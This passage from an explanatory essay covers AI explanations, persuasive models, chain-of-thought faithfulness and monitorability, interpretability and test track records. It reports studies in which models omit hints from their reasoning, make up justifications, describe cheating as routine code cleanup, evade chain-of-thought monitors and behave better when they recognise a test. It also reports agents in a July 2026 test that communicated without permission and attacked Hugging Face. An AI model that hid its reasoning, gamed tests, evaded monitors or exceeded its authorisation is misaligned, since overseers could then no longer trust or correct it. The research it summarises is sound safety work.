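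### Fluent explanations from language models

Language models explain themselves in prose that readers might mistake for competence. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 participants difficult factual questions and answers attributed to an invented model called Theta. The researchers had prepared the answers in advance with ChatGPT and the search tool Perplexity. They varied whether each answer was right, whether it came with supporting details, and whether it included links to sources. The supporting details were meant to show why the answer was correct, but did not necessarily match how a model reached it.

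Those details made participants rely more on right and wrong answers alike. They also made participants more confident and less likely to ask a follow-up question, which left them fewer chances to discover a mistake. Links to sources also increased reliance on right answers, though less than explanations did, but they reduced reliance on wrong ones. This fits the cost account, since a link lets people easily check an answer against something other than the model's own words.

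Participants also relied less on a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself. But only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, a small basis for a general conclusion. This protection may also fade as models improve, because a more capable model can be wrong without contradicting itself.

Links to sources don't always help either. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), reviewing earlier experiments, reports that citations can raise trust even when they support a claim poorly. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that showed the evidence for each claim beside a model's answers to questions about research papers. The 26 participants reported less trust in the model when they used the interface, but they didn't rely on the model significantly less. A study this small could easily miss a modest change in reliance. Still, the participants' reports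 alone would have suggested that the interface had made them more careful.

An explanation can also go wrong by leaving something out, as when the AI in the heart-failure trial didn't mention the antifungal medicine. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 participants a picture and a short text about a moral situation, with a model's verdict and its step-by-step reasoning. The researchers had left some of the reasoning intact and planted a single kind of error in the rest. They asked each participant whether the reasoning contained an error.

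| Reasoning | Participants who reported an error |
|---|---|
| No planted error | 15.5% |
| A missing step or premise | 39.4% |
| An invented detail | 66.3% |
| A contradiction | 69.0% |

About 15% of participants reported an error even when there was none, so the 39% for omissions overstates how many people noticed the gap. The question also told them to consider whether there was an error, which readers of a chatbot's answer seldom do. The researchers found that omissions were also the most common flaw in reasoning that models produced without tampering. Readers are therefore least able to judge sufficiency, the test that models seem to fail most often.

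People who agreed with the verdict usually said they trusted the system, whether or not its reasoning was sound. The correlation between agreement and trust was 0.82, but this doesn't show which came first, because people may excuse bad reasoning for a verdict they like, or reject a verdict after noticing bad reasoning. The effect of tone is clearer because Park and colleagues assigned it at random. When the reasoning used phrases such as "it is evident that", participants caught fewer errors, but they didn't agree more with the verdict or report more trust. Asking them how much they trusted the system would not have revealed that they were reading less critically.

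### Systems that can convince regardless of truth

A model designed to persuade can do more than express confidence. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in four experiments covering 18,978 conversations. In the first three, members of the public rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. The researchers didn't tell them whether their partner was a person or an AI.

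The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for a £1,000 prize. They shifted opinions by 8.3 points more than a chat about something unrelated did, and the AI shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than they did. Coaching the debaters, which included practice against the AI that had beaten them, did not significantly improve their results. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. The AI raised donations by about 21 pence, and professional fundraisers raised them by about 7 pence.

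The AI's advantage seems to have come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of factual claims in a conversation was a better predictor of how far opinions moved than the number of accurate claims. Listeners' sense that a partner had made things up was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with the share of that partner's claims that were inaccurate.

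When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. An explanation may not need a lasting effect, because it only has to convince someone until she signs the consent form.

This ability makes explanations less valuable, as the example of the surgeon and her 100 recommendations shows. If explanations convince her of 95% of the right recommendations and 30% of the wrong ones, she will be convinced of 76 right recommendations and 6 wrong ones. Finding an explanation convincing then raises the chance that the advice is right from 80% to about 93%. If the system becomes more persuasive and also convinces her of 90% of the wrong recommendations, she will be convinced of 76 right ones and 18 wrong ones. The chance is then only about 81%,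 so finding an explanation convincing gives her almost no evidence that the advice is right.

A system trained on human approval could mislead a user without intending to. Even if she reads every word carefully, she may be unable to tell a sound argument from an equally plausible unsound one. To avoid being misled, she needs evidence whose value doesn't depend on how convincing the system is, such as a source she can open, a test she can run, or a rival with the ability and motive to expose a false claim.

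The experiments don't show that ordinary explanations mislead people this often, because Hackenburg and colleagues instructed the AI to persuade. The policy questions had no agreed right answer, and nobody argued the other side, as an opponent in a debate between AIs would. The accuracy of the AI's claims also varied widely between models, and some models were more accurate than the human persuaders. Listeners could benefit from talking to those models, but they would need some other way to identify them.

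### Experts, long use and stronger systems

Most participants in the overreliance experiments were online workers who spent about 15 minutes on a task that mattered little to them. Bansal and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to experts in high-stakes fields such as medical diagnosis. The theory that people weigh the effort of checking an AI against the benefit suggests that experts would often do better, because they can check some explanations faster and have more to lose from a mistake. If an AI marks part of an X-ray as a broken bone, for instance, a radiologist can often tell at a glance whether it is one. But hospital specialists may have less time per case than the online workers did, and expertise doesn't make checking easier when the AI relies on something that no expert has learned to see.

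Short experiments also show little about what people learn over months of use. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, participants found out after each answer whether they had been right. One got several answers wrong on their own and decided to follow the AI every time, while another stopped listening to it after two bad recommendations. Surgeons who never learn whether an operation was necessary can't adjust their trust in either direction.

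The simulated AIs in the overreliance experiments were also much weaker than today's systems, because the researchers set them to be right only 75% or 80% of the time. If the accountant's AI made a mistake in one return out of 100 instead of one in five, a perfect check would save her only half a minute on average. She would sensibly stop checking most returns and would then accept nearly all the remaining mistakes. Higher accuracy could therefore make people safer overall but worse at catching errors.

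In all of these experiments, experts could have worked out the advice for themselves. The largest mazes came closest to being an exception because they were laborious to solve, and explanations helped people with those. When people can't do a task at all, an explanation may be their only way to check the answer, so it could be more valuable than in any of these studies. Researchers could test this by giving specialists an AI's advice on past patients whose outcomes are known, with explanations for half of them, and counting how much of the wrong advice the specialists accept.

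## Tests of whether models state their real reasons

An explanation can help a specialist check an answer she couldn't have reached herself, but only if it is faithful to what produced the answer. Researchers can test a language model's explanations for faithfulness by asking it a question, then asking again with one fact changed. Most of their tests concern the model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before answering.

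### Planting a hint

The usual test is to add a hint to a question and check whether the model mentions the hint. For example, a tester asks a model which hormone lowers blood sugar and offers (A) glucagon, (B) cortisol, (C) insulin and (D) adrenaline.

1. She asks the question without a hint. The model answers (C), which is right.
2. She starts a new conversation and puts one sentence above the same question: a Stanford professor thinks the answer is (A).
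3. The model now answers (A). Nothing else in the question has changed, so the hint probably changed the answer.
4. She reads the chain of thought. The model has written that the pancreas releases glucagon to keep blood sugar steady, so (A) fits best. It hasn't mentioned the professor, and she marks the chain unfaithful.

Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava used a hint like this in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025). They had another model judge the chains of thought rather than search for the word "professor", because a model may mention a hint only to compare it with an answer it has already reached.

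Suppose the tester repeats the procedure with 200 questions. The model switches to the hinted answer on 80 of them, and its explanation cites the hint as a reason in 20 of those, so it scores 25%. The other 120 questions don't count, because the hint had no visible effect on them. Models sometimes change their answers at random, so a careful tester corrects for switches that would have happened without the hint.

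The method goes back to Miles Turpin and colleagues' *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one version, they showed GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 worked examples in which the right answer was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions and wrote arguments for it. Biases like this lowered accuracy by as much as 36% on a set of 13 tasks. Turpin and colleagues read 426 explanations that supported biased answers and found only one that mentioned the bias.

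Those models wrote out their reasoning only because the researchers asked them to. Newer "reasoning models" learn to write long chains of thought through reinforcement learning, which rewards them when the final answer is right. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two of them in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They used six kinds of hint: an expert's opinion, an answer the model had supposedly given before, a visual pattern marking one option, an answer in the question's metadata, an answer in the grading code, and a message offering an answer obtained without permission.

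According to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it used one, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Their unfaithful chains of thought were longer on average than their faithful ones, so the models weren't leaving out the hint simply to be brief.

The Anthropic team also trained Claude further by rewarding correct answers to hard problems. This made its chains more faithful at first, but faithfulness levelled off at 28% on one set of exam questions and 20% on another. In a separate experiment, the team rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that hints pointed to. The models learned to choose these answers more than 99% of the time, but in most versions of the experiment they mentioned the hint in under 2% of their chains. They often made up a justification for the wrong answer instead.

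These results matter for anyone using a model as a second opinion. Suppose a surgeon writes in her notes that she is inclined to operate, and a language model reads the notes along with the scans and recommends surgery. Its chain of thought might mention only the scans. The surgeon would think she had independent support, when the model might have been repeating her view.

### What a missing mention proves

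In the hormone example, the model may have chosen (A) at once and then made up an argument for it. Or the professor's opinion may have led it to write about glucagon first, and that text may then have led it to (A). In that case, the written steps helped produce the answer, and the model left out only what had prompted them.

Zaman and Srivastava object that the hint test classifies both kinds of chain as unfaithful. Exame reports that, for some models, more than half of the chains that failed the hint test counted as faithful by other measures. The models tested were small, with at most about eight billion parameters, so the share might be quite different in a large reasoning model.

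*Thought Branches* (2025) describes a way to tell the two cases apart. Researchers repeatedly restart a model from different points in its chain of thought and see where the final answers begin to shift. An early shift would suggest that the hint changed how the model framed the question, and a late one that it changed how the model weighed the evidence. They found that an unmentioned hint tended to work through a small bias that built up over many sentences. This supports Zaman and Srivastava to some extent, since a chain that carries the bias helps produce the answer.

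But it does little to help the surgeon. A chain of reasoning that leaves out her notes fails on sufficiency even if every step in it is real, because she would give the advice less weight if she knew it had started from her notes.

The percentages also depend on how testers word the hints. *Lie to Me* (2026) used the same six kinds of hint in blunter language, for instance by describing the professor as an expert in the subject, and warned that blunter hints may sway models more and get mentioned more. The 25% and 39% therefore apply to particular hints in exam questions and don't measure how honest a model is in general.

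### Comparing a model's account with its computation

In the hint test, researchers infer what happened inside a model from its answers. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, instead looked inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller commercial models. They built a more readable approximation of it from 30 million "features", patterns of activity that often stand for something a person can name, such as "Texas" or "a number ending in 9". For a given question, they traced which features influenced which others. They then suppressed some of those features in the original model to see whether its output changed as they had predicted from the tracing.

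Researchers asked Haiku to add 36 and 59. It used two paths at once. One roughly estimated the sum at about 92, and the other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ended in 5. Together these gave 95. But when the researchers asked Haiku how it had got the answer, its reply described adding the ones, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens.

That account justifies the answer, but it doesn't describe what the model did. Lindsey and colleagues think the mismatch arises because the model learned to add and to explain addition in different ways. Its explanations imitate the ones in its training text, where people described their own methods. Haiku's mistake resembles that of the people who sincerely explained why they had chosen a photograph they had actually rejected.

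The same method showed Haiku working backwards from a hint. The researchers gave it a problem that required it to find the cosine of 23,423 and multiply it by 5, and told it that a person had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. Haiku can't directly compute that cosine, which is about 0.755. It wrote that the cosine was 0.8, which makes the product exactly 4. The tracing showed that it had got 0.8 by dividing the suggested answer by 5. When the researchers suggested a different answer, Haiku changed its steps to reach that one. When the problem used a square root that Haiku could calculate, it reached the right answer whatever they suggested.

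A medical example was more encouraging. Lindsey and colleagues described to Haiku a woman thirty weeks pregnant with pain under her right ribs, high blood pressure and slightly raised liver enzymes, and asked which other symptom to check for. Haiku suggested disturbed vision. Features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous disorder of pregnancy, had become active, though the word was not in the question. When the researchers suppressed these features, Haiku instead suggested loss of appetite, which fits a gallbladder problem. A doctor could therefore have learned from the features that Haiku's first suggestion was based on possible pre-eclampsia, without relying on the model's own explanation.

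However, the method gave satisfying results for only about a quarter of the questions the researchers tried, and even then it captured only a small part of what the model was doing. The researchers also had a good idea of what they were looking for. The tracing couldn't show why Haiku had paid attention to the person's answer.

### What a model is able to report

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, provide some evidence that Haiku could not have described how it really added the numbers, even if it had tried its hardest to be honest. They looked for the part of a model's internal activity that it is ready to put into words.

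Their tool, the Jacobian lens, takes the activity at some point inside a model and lists the words that this activity makes the model more likely to produce, either immediately or later. It uses the derivative of the last layer's activity with respect to an earlier layer's. The researchers average this derivative over a thousand texts, so the list reflects what the model is disposed to talk about in general, not just what it is about to write in one sentence.

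In Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), Gurnee and colleagues found that a small, changing set of concepts inside the model behaves differently from everything else in it. The model can report these concepts, call them up when told to, and use them in reasoning. When the researchers suppressed the set, the model still wrote fluently and understood what it read, but it struggled with more complex reasoning. The paper compares these concepts to thoughts a reader is aware of, such as planning a shopping trip, and the rest to the brain circuits that adjust her posture without her awareness. It takes no position on whether models experience anything.

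So a model may be unable to report most of its own processing, however honest it is. The two paths that Haiku used for addition may well be part of what it can't report, though nobody has tested that. But a model does seem able to report much of what it uses for deliberate reasoning, which is what a patient would most want to know about. In one experiment, the researchers trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour improved even when nobody interrupted, which suggests that what a model is prepared to say is connected to how it silently reasons.

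But a model doesn't always report what it could. In some safety tests, the lens picked up words such as "fake" and "fictional" that never appeared in the model's answers, which is a sign that the model had recognised the test. In a model that researchers had trained to write malicious code, the lens found "secretly" and "trick". Training a model to be more candid might bring such thoughts into its explanations, but wouldn't help it explain processing it can't access.

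In its basic form, the lens can identify only concepts that correspond to a single word or piece of a word. If a model relied on something that has no name, like the texture in the pancreas scans, the lens could not identify it. The lens's readings from roughly the first third of the model are also mostly noise.

### Why chains of thought may still be useful

Someone watching for dangerous behaviour needs less from a chain of thought than a patient does, because the chain can omit a good deal as long as it reveals any plan to cheat or do harm. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that chains often do reveal such plans. This large group, which included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, proposes that developers use a monitor, usually another AI, to read a model's chains and flag anything suspicious.

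Their main argument depends on the design of the Transformer, which nearly all leading language models use. A Transformer passes text upward through a fixed stack of layers, and results from the upper layers can get back to the lower ones only as text the model has written. A long series of steps, each depending on the last, must therefore pass through the chain of thought at some point, much as most people need paper to multiply two long numbers. If the most dangerous actions take that much planning, some of the planning must appear in the text. Models also tend to write out their reasoning when they don't need to, and researchers have found them writing "Let's hack" before cheating on a task.

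In the hint tests, a model needs no written reasoning to pick the answer a professor suggested, so it can easily leave the hint out of what it writes. Omitting a hint is therefore weak evidence that the model could also omit a long and complicated plan. Korbak and colleagues point out that tests of this kind don't separate what a model has to write from what it merely tends to write.

They don't claim that a chain contains everything relevant. A model might write only the innocent part of its reasoning, or use words in a private sense that readers can't decode. They also name several pressures that could make chains less useful:

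- More reinforcement learning that rewards only the final result could let chains drift away from ordinary English.
- Training a model to write chains that look good could teach it to hide bad reasoning instead of giving it up.
- Training only the final answers to look good could have a similar effect, since the same network writes both.
- New designs could let models do long reasoning internally, without writing it down.

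Korbak and colleagues asked developers to measure monitorability, meaning how well someone who reads a model's chain of thought and actions can predict or detect behaviour of concern. They also asked developers to publish the results and consider them when deciding what to release. They made no recommendation about showing chains of thought to users. Users who saw the chains could report problems, but a company embarrassed by what users found might train the model to write more presentable ones.

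### Measuring monitorability

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) uses a language model to grade chains of thought for legibility (whether a reader can follow them) and coverage (whether they contain the reasoning needed to reach the answer). Legibility corresponds roughly to understanding, and coverage to sufficiency. A chain could score well on both even if the model made it up after reaching its answer.

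OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* introduced a set of tests that compare a monitor's verdict with what actually happened. In some, testers change something, such as by adding a hint, and the monitor has to say whether the change affected the answer. In others, the monitor has to identify the steps a model took on a problem with few possible solutions, or say whether the model cheated. OpenAI reported that monitors could do far better when they read a model's chain of thought than when they read only its actions and answers. OpenAI later released many of the tests and added results to its published reports on older models.

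The score multiplies the share of bad behaviour a monitor catches by the share of innocent behaviour it passes. A monitor that catches 80% and passes 90% scores 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72. One that flagged everything would catch all the bad behaviour but score zero, because it would pass no innocent behaviour.

OpenAI also measures how well a model can control its chain of thought, by giving it instructions about the chain itself, such as using only lowercase letters. A model that can't follow such instructions probably can't disguise its reasoning either. In March 2026, the company published reassuring results under the title *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, but the reassurance ended about six months later.

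### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The accompanying safety report, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), described a "substantial decrease" in chain-of-thought monitorability compared with earlier models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published the same day, listed the decline among the most important facts about the launch. The table compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and includes results from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI).

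| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Chains that followed an instruction about the chain itself, among those of 750 to 1,250 tokens (OpenAI) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Chains that followed such an instruction (AISI) | 48% | 93% |
| Length of competition maths problem, in human working time, that it solved half the time without a chain (AISI) | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |

The last row matters for Korbak and colleagues' argument because a model that can do more without writing anything down has to reveal its reasoning on fewer tasks. AISI warned that its figure may be too high, since Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, but even half the increase would be large.

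In an OpenAI example that combines these abilities, testers asked Astra which official had a certain nickname and told it to think about anything except the question. Astra answered correctly, but its chain of thought described sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug and contained nothing about how it reached the answer.

Most of the decline came from Astra writing shorter chains, some of them empty. When it wrote longer chains, it was nearly as easy to monitor as Sol on several tests, but some differences remained. On one set of health questions, a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its chain gave a rationale that looked independent of the patient. Its final answers acknowledged the opinion more often than Sol's did, so readers could sometimes learn more from the answer than from the reasoning. On coding tasks that it could complete only by cheating, Astra often described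 its workaround as routine code cleanup, while Sol more openly wrote that it was getting round a restriction. OpenAI didn't think this was necessarily deliberate.

When OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors, Astra sometimes succeeded, though apparently only on tasks it could do without written reasoning. The company released the model anyway, mainly because its tests suggested that Astra was more likely than Sol to respect safety restrictions. OpenAI said it wouldn't accept further decline beyond some limit without new ways to show that its models behave well in unfamiliar situations, but it didn't specify the limit.

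### Why monitorability fell

OpenAI tries to hide chains of thought from the automated graders that score its models' work in training. If a grader marked a model down for writing "Let's hack", the model might learn to cheat without writing it. But OpenAI has disclosed that graders saw the chains in some training runs for recent models. It presented evidence that this hadn't damaged monitorability, and *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, mostly agreed with its analysis. OpenAI was fairly confident that no significant grading of this kind had taken place for Astra, so hiding the chains doesn't seem to be enough to keep them informative.

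Astra's design is another possible cause of its greater control over its chain of thought. It uses a "looped" Transformer, which can send information through the same layers more than once before writing the next word. OpenAI was quite confident that changes in design didn't explain the greater control. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts were alarmed less by Astra itself than by the prospect that other companies would take the technique further, until models did all their reasoning out of sight.

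That statement doesn't cover Astra's greater ability to work without a chain. Two months later, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) that some design changes do improve that ability, as does making a model better at predicting text in the first stage of training. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase a model's control over its chain. The researchers acknowledged that both abilities are imperfect stand-ins for monitorability, but they expected more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their chains.

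Most of the pressures identified as making AI harder to monitor come from ordinary work to improve models. A company could avoid a particular design, but it can hardly stop improving how well its models predict text. On 2 December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that, in tests on unreleased models, several properties that make AI monitorable were weakening.

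By then OpenAI had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that the new model was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. He doubts that such monitoring will be very useful for long in the cases that matter most.

An AISI experiment suggests that a model's chain of thought can even mislead a monitor. According to Exame, GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed records from a simulation in which GPT-6 Astra had broken the rules. GPT-6.2 Astra missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full chain of thought. The chains may have made the violations look reasonable, much as fluent explanations led people to accept wrong advice. But OpenAI's report didn't give the number of records or explain the difference, and other studies have found that chains help monitors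 catch problems they would otherwise miss.

The two models also came from the same family and may share blind spots. OpenAI had temporarily asked AISI to use only OpenAI's models to read the full chains, and AISI said the restriction made its evaluations less effective.

### Can interpretability take over?

If chains of thought become less informative, researchers could rely more on methods that examine a model's internal workings. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued for these methods in his essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He hoped for something like a brain scan for AI that would reveal whether a model tended to lie or seek power, and he set his company the goal of reliably detecting most problems in models by 2027. He feared that very powerful AI might arrive before such a scan was ready. He took encouragement from an exercise in which one Anthropic team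 planted a fault in a model and several other teams found it, some with the help of interpretability tools.

Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, took a less optimistic view the same year in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*. He argued that current tools capture only part of what a model computes, and that researchers can't be sure the missing part is harmless. Finding signs of deception would be valuable, but failing to find any wouldn't show that a model was honest. He thought methods that study only a model's behaviour also have serious weaknesses, because a capable model could behave well to avoid detection. He recommended combining several imperfect methods, including interpretability.

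So far, later work fits Nanda's argument better than Amodei's hopes. The Jacobian lens revealed traces of bad intentions, but in models that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model that other researchers had trained to pursue a hidden goal and conceal it. They found features linked to the goal that were active in all 100 short conversations they tried. These results show that the tools can uncover something a model conceals, but not how often they would miss a problem that nobody had planted.

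Interpretability would be most useful to the hospital for checking a specific claim, such as that the model recommended surgery because a duct had widened. Showing that nothing else influenced the advice would be much harder.

AI researchers expected problems of this kind before most of these experiments took place. In a survey by the research group AI Impacts, published in 2024 as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 912 researchers estimated how likely it was that users of typical leading AI systems in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for a system's choices. This meant that the AI would correctly explain its internal decision-making in a way people could understand. Only about 20% gave this better than even odds.

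Users usually see less of a model's reasoning than the researchers in these studies do. OpenAI gives its customers summaries instead of the full chain of thought. In AISI's tests of Astra, up to 80% of those summaries were missing on long simulated hacking tasks.

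## How far a good track record can replace understanding

The main alternative to intelligibility is a good track record. A hospital could ignore its AI's explanations and ask only how often the system has been right. People already rely on many things because of their results, including medicines whose workings nobody understands. Wood's handlers rely in the same way on animals whose habits they know, and Baron's example of the alien recipe device depends on the same kind of inference from past results.

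### Computational reliabilism

Philosophers called reliabilists hold that a belief is justified if the process that produced it usually leads to true beliefs. A woman who sees rain through her window is justified in believing that it is raining, even if she knows nothing about how eyes work. Durán and Formanek's *Grounds for trust* (2019) extended this idea, under the name computational reliabilism, to computer simulations too complex for anyone to follow step by step. Durán and Jongsma's *Who is afraid of black box algorithms* (2021) applied it to medicine, arguing that an algorithm's reliability can give doctors reason to trust its results even when the algorithm is not transparent.

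Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, gives a version for machine learning. A person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if a reliable algorithm produced it, and a reliable algorithm is one whose outputs are true most of the time. Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, present this as an account of reliance and discuss separately what else trust might require. They describe three kinds of evidence, or "reliability indicators":

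- *Technical performance* covers how well engineers built and tested the system. The pancreas AI's makers could compare its past advice with tissue samples from patients who had the operation.
- *Scientific practice* covers how well the system fits established knowledge. Specialists could check that its training data used accepted definitions of harmless and cancerous growths.
- *Social construction* covers scrutiny by other people. Rival hospitals could repeat the tests and publish their criticisms.

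A hospital could collect all this evidence without knowing how the system reached any particular recommendation. Durán and Pozzi argue that the hospital would still need the evidence even if it had explanations. If it used a second program to explain the first, it would need a reason to believe the second program's account, perhaps from a third program. Eventually somebody has to compare the results with what happened to patients.

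Durán insists that reliability is a propensity, meaning what the algorithm would do across an appropriate range of cases, including new ones, and not just its track record. He illustrates the difference with a network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 to pick out criminals from over 1,850 identity photographs. They reported about 95% accuracy. When they retrained the network with the labels "criminal" and "non-criminal" assigned at random, its accuracy fell to 48%, so it had apparently learned a real pattern in the photographs. Durán argues that the network's output is still not a good reason to believe that a person is a criminal, because criminality depends on laws and social conditions that the network did not take into account.

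This is a good argument against relying on accuracy alone, but it also shows how much the theory depends on understanding the system. Critics could reject the classifier because they knew it judged people by their faces. Nobody knows what the texture in the pancreas scans is, so specialists can't say whether a system that relies on it fits medical science. They would have to depend mostly on the other two indicators.

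A system may also be reliable in one place and not in another. Durán gives the example of Watson for Oncology, IBM's system for advising on cancer treatment. It succeeded in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs matched local clinicians' best diagnoses. The clinicians may sometimes have been wrong, but they clearly didn't take Watson's American record as enough to show that it was right.

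Durán and Pozzi themselves raise two objections to computational reliabilism. The first is that a medical AI that tells a cancer patient she is healthy still counts as reliable if it is usually right. Their definition sets a low bar, since a system that was right 51% of the time would pass. The second, which they call the "tyranny of the few", is that people seldom have all the relevant indicators, so the few they have may count for too much. For example, the pancreas AI's impressive three-year record could distract the hospital from how little evidence it has about young patients.

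### The precedent of medicines

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London argued that medicine already accepts a good track record as evidence for treatments it can't fully explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder without a settled explanation of why it works. Careful trials justify these prescriptions, and London thought such trials could also justify using an accurate but opaque diagnostic system.

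Durán and Pozzi likewise take drug approval as a model. Before a new drug reaches patients, researchers run pilot studies and controlled trials, argue about the results and try to replicate them. Regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration also require independent testing.

Their example of such scrutiny comes from the COVID-19 pandemic. Researchers used a system from BenevolentAI to search for existing medicines that might help, and it suggested baricitinib, an arthritis drug. Other scientists warned that baricitinib might increase herpes infections in some patients, and the team became more cautious about recommending it for those patients. However, this system was partly transparent. It displayed the proteins that baricitinib acts on and reasons to avoid several alternatives, so the scientists could debate a proposed mechanism as well as the result.

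The pancreas AI is like a drug in the ways that matter for London's argument. It takes a scan and returns a recommendation, so researchers can test it on patients much as they would test a drug.

The comparison with drugs is much weaker for AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own. An agent may find new ways to reach its goal when conditions change, and it may be able to tell when researchers are testing it. An aspirin tablet has no goals, and it has the same effect whether or not it is part of a trial. A manufacturer can also make sure that the tablets on sale match the ones in the trial, while an AI company may replace its model a few months after testing it.

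### What a clean record proves

Suppose a company tries an AI agent on 3,000 tasks and it never fails. If the agent's true failure rate is *p*, the chance that it succeeds at one task is 1 − *p*, and the chance that it succeeds at *n* independent tasks in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that the record doesn't rule out with 95% confidence, the company sets this chance equal to 5%:

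(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. For 3,000 tasks, the limit is 3/3,000, or 1 in 1,000. An agent that failed that often would still have about a 5% chance of completing all 3,000 without a failure.

| Tests without a failure | Highest failure rate not ruled out | Failures this would mean in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
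| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in a million | 1 |

These are upper limits, and the true failure rate could be zero. Whether a limit is low enough depends on how much harm a failure would cause. A company could tolerate 1,000 misfiled invoices in a million, but not 1,000 deleted patient databases.

A large record can also contain little evidence about a particular group. Suppose the pancreas AI's record includes only 12 patients under forty, and the AI was right about all of them. The 3/*n* shortcut is rough for such small numbers, but the exact calculation shows that the system could still be wrong about 22% of patients that age.

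The formula assumes that the tests are independent. But 3,000 copies of one model working on nearly identical tasks will tend to succeed or fail together, unlike 3,000 surgeons, who would make different mistakes. Testing the model 3,000 times this way might provide no more evidence than a few dozen varied tests.

Relying on a track record also assumes that real use resembles the tests. This is reasonable if testers choose cases at random from the ones the system will handle, as they could for software that sorts mail, but not if someone is looking for the system's weaknesses. A hacker who finds one input that makes an agent fail can use it a thousand times, however rarely it appeared in testing.

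### Agents that recognise a test

Even without attacks or changes to its tasks, an agent's test record can be misleading if the agent can recognise when it is being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness.

Suppose an agent breaks its rules on one task in 50 when it thinks the task is real, but never when it recognises a test. It recognises 95% of tests and never mistakes a real task for a test. In 3,000 tests, it would break its rules about three times, so a company relying on these tests would expect about 1,000 violations in a million real tasks. There would be about 20,000. Running more tests would make the company's estimate more precise, but it would still be about 20 times too low.

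In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI for deceptive behaviour, reported that after they trained OpenAI's o3 model not to break rules covertly, its covert violations fell from 13% to 0.4% across their tests. But the trained model's chain of thought contained more remarks that it might be in a test. The researchers found that awareness of being tested made covert violations less likely, so they couldn't rule out that it explained part of the improvement.

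A model can behave better in tests than in real use without trying to deceive anyone. Training may have rewarded it for behaving well in artificial situations that don't closely resemble real ones. People relying on its record would be equally mistaken whether or not it meant to deceive them.

Testers can make their tests more realistic, or they can count failures in actual use, though the second method detects each failure only after it happens. Interpretability could also help. When a tool such as the Jacobian lens suggests that a model has recognised a test, testers can give the result less weight. Understanding even a small part of what a model is doing can therefore help people decide how far to rely on its track record.

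### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of AI agents that were supposed to work separately. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them had started communicating without permission. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

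METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, had already judged in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that agents inside AI companies could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", in which they operate without authorisation, but couldn't make them highly robust. METR expected that robustness to increase substantially in the following months. This was a useful warning about what agents could do, but it fell far short of forecasting that hundreds of them would cooperate in an attack.

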